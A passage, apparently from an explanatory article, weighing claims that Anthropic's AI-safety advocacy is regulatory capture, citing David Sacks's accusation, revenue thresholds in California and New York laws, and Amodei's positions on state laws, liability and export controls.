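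Other critics see self-interest. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. Amodei acknowledges that his company's advocacy draws accusations of hype and regulatory capture. The suspicion has some basis, because a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can afford auditors and evaluators much more easily than a small rival.

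The details of the proposals are a partial answer. The California and New York laws reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which spares most small companies. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei arguing that states should be free to pass stronger laws and that following the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, neither of which would obviously help Anthropic. A mandatory wait would also set back the leading developer most, because it would apply whenever a company had a significantly better model to use. However, Amodei also supports export controls, which directly hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.
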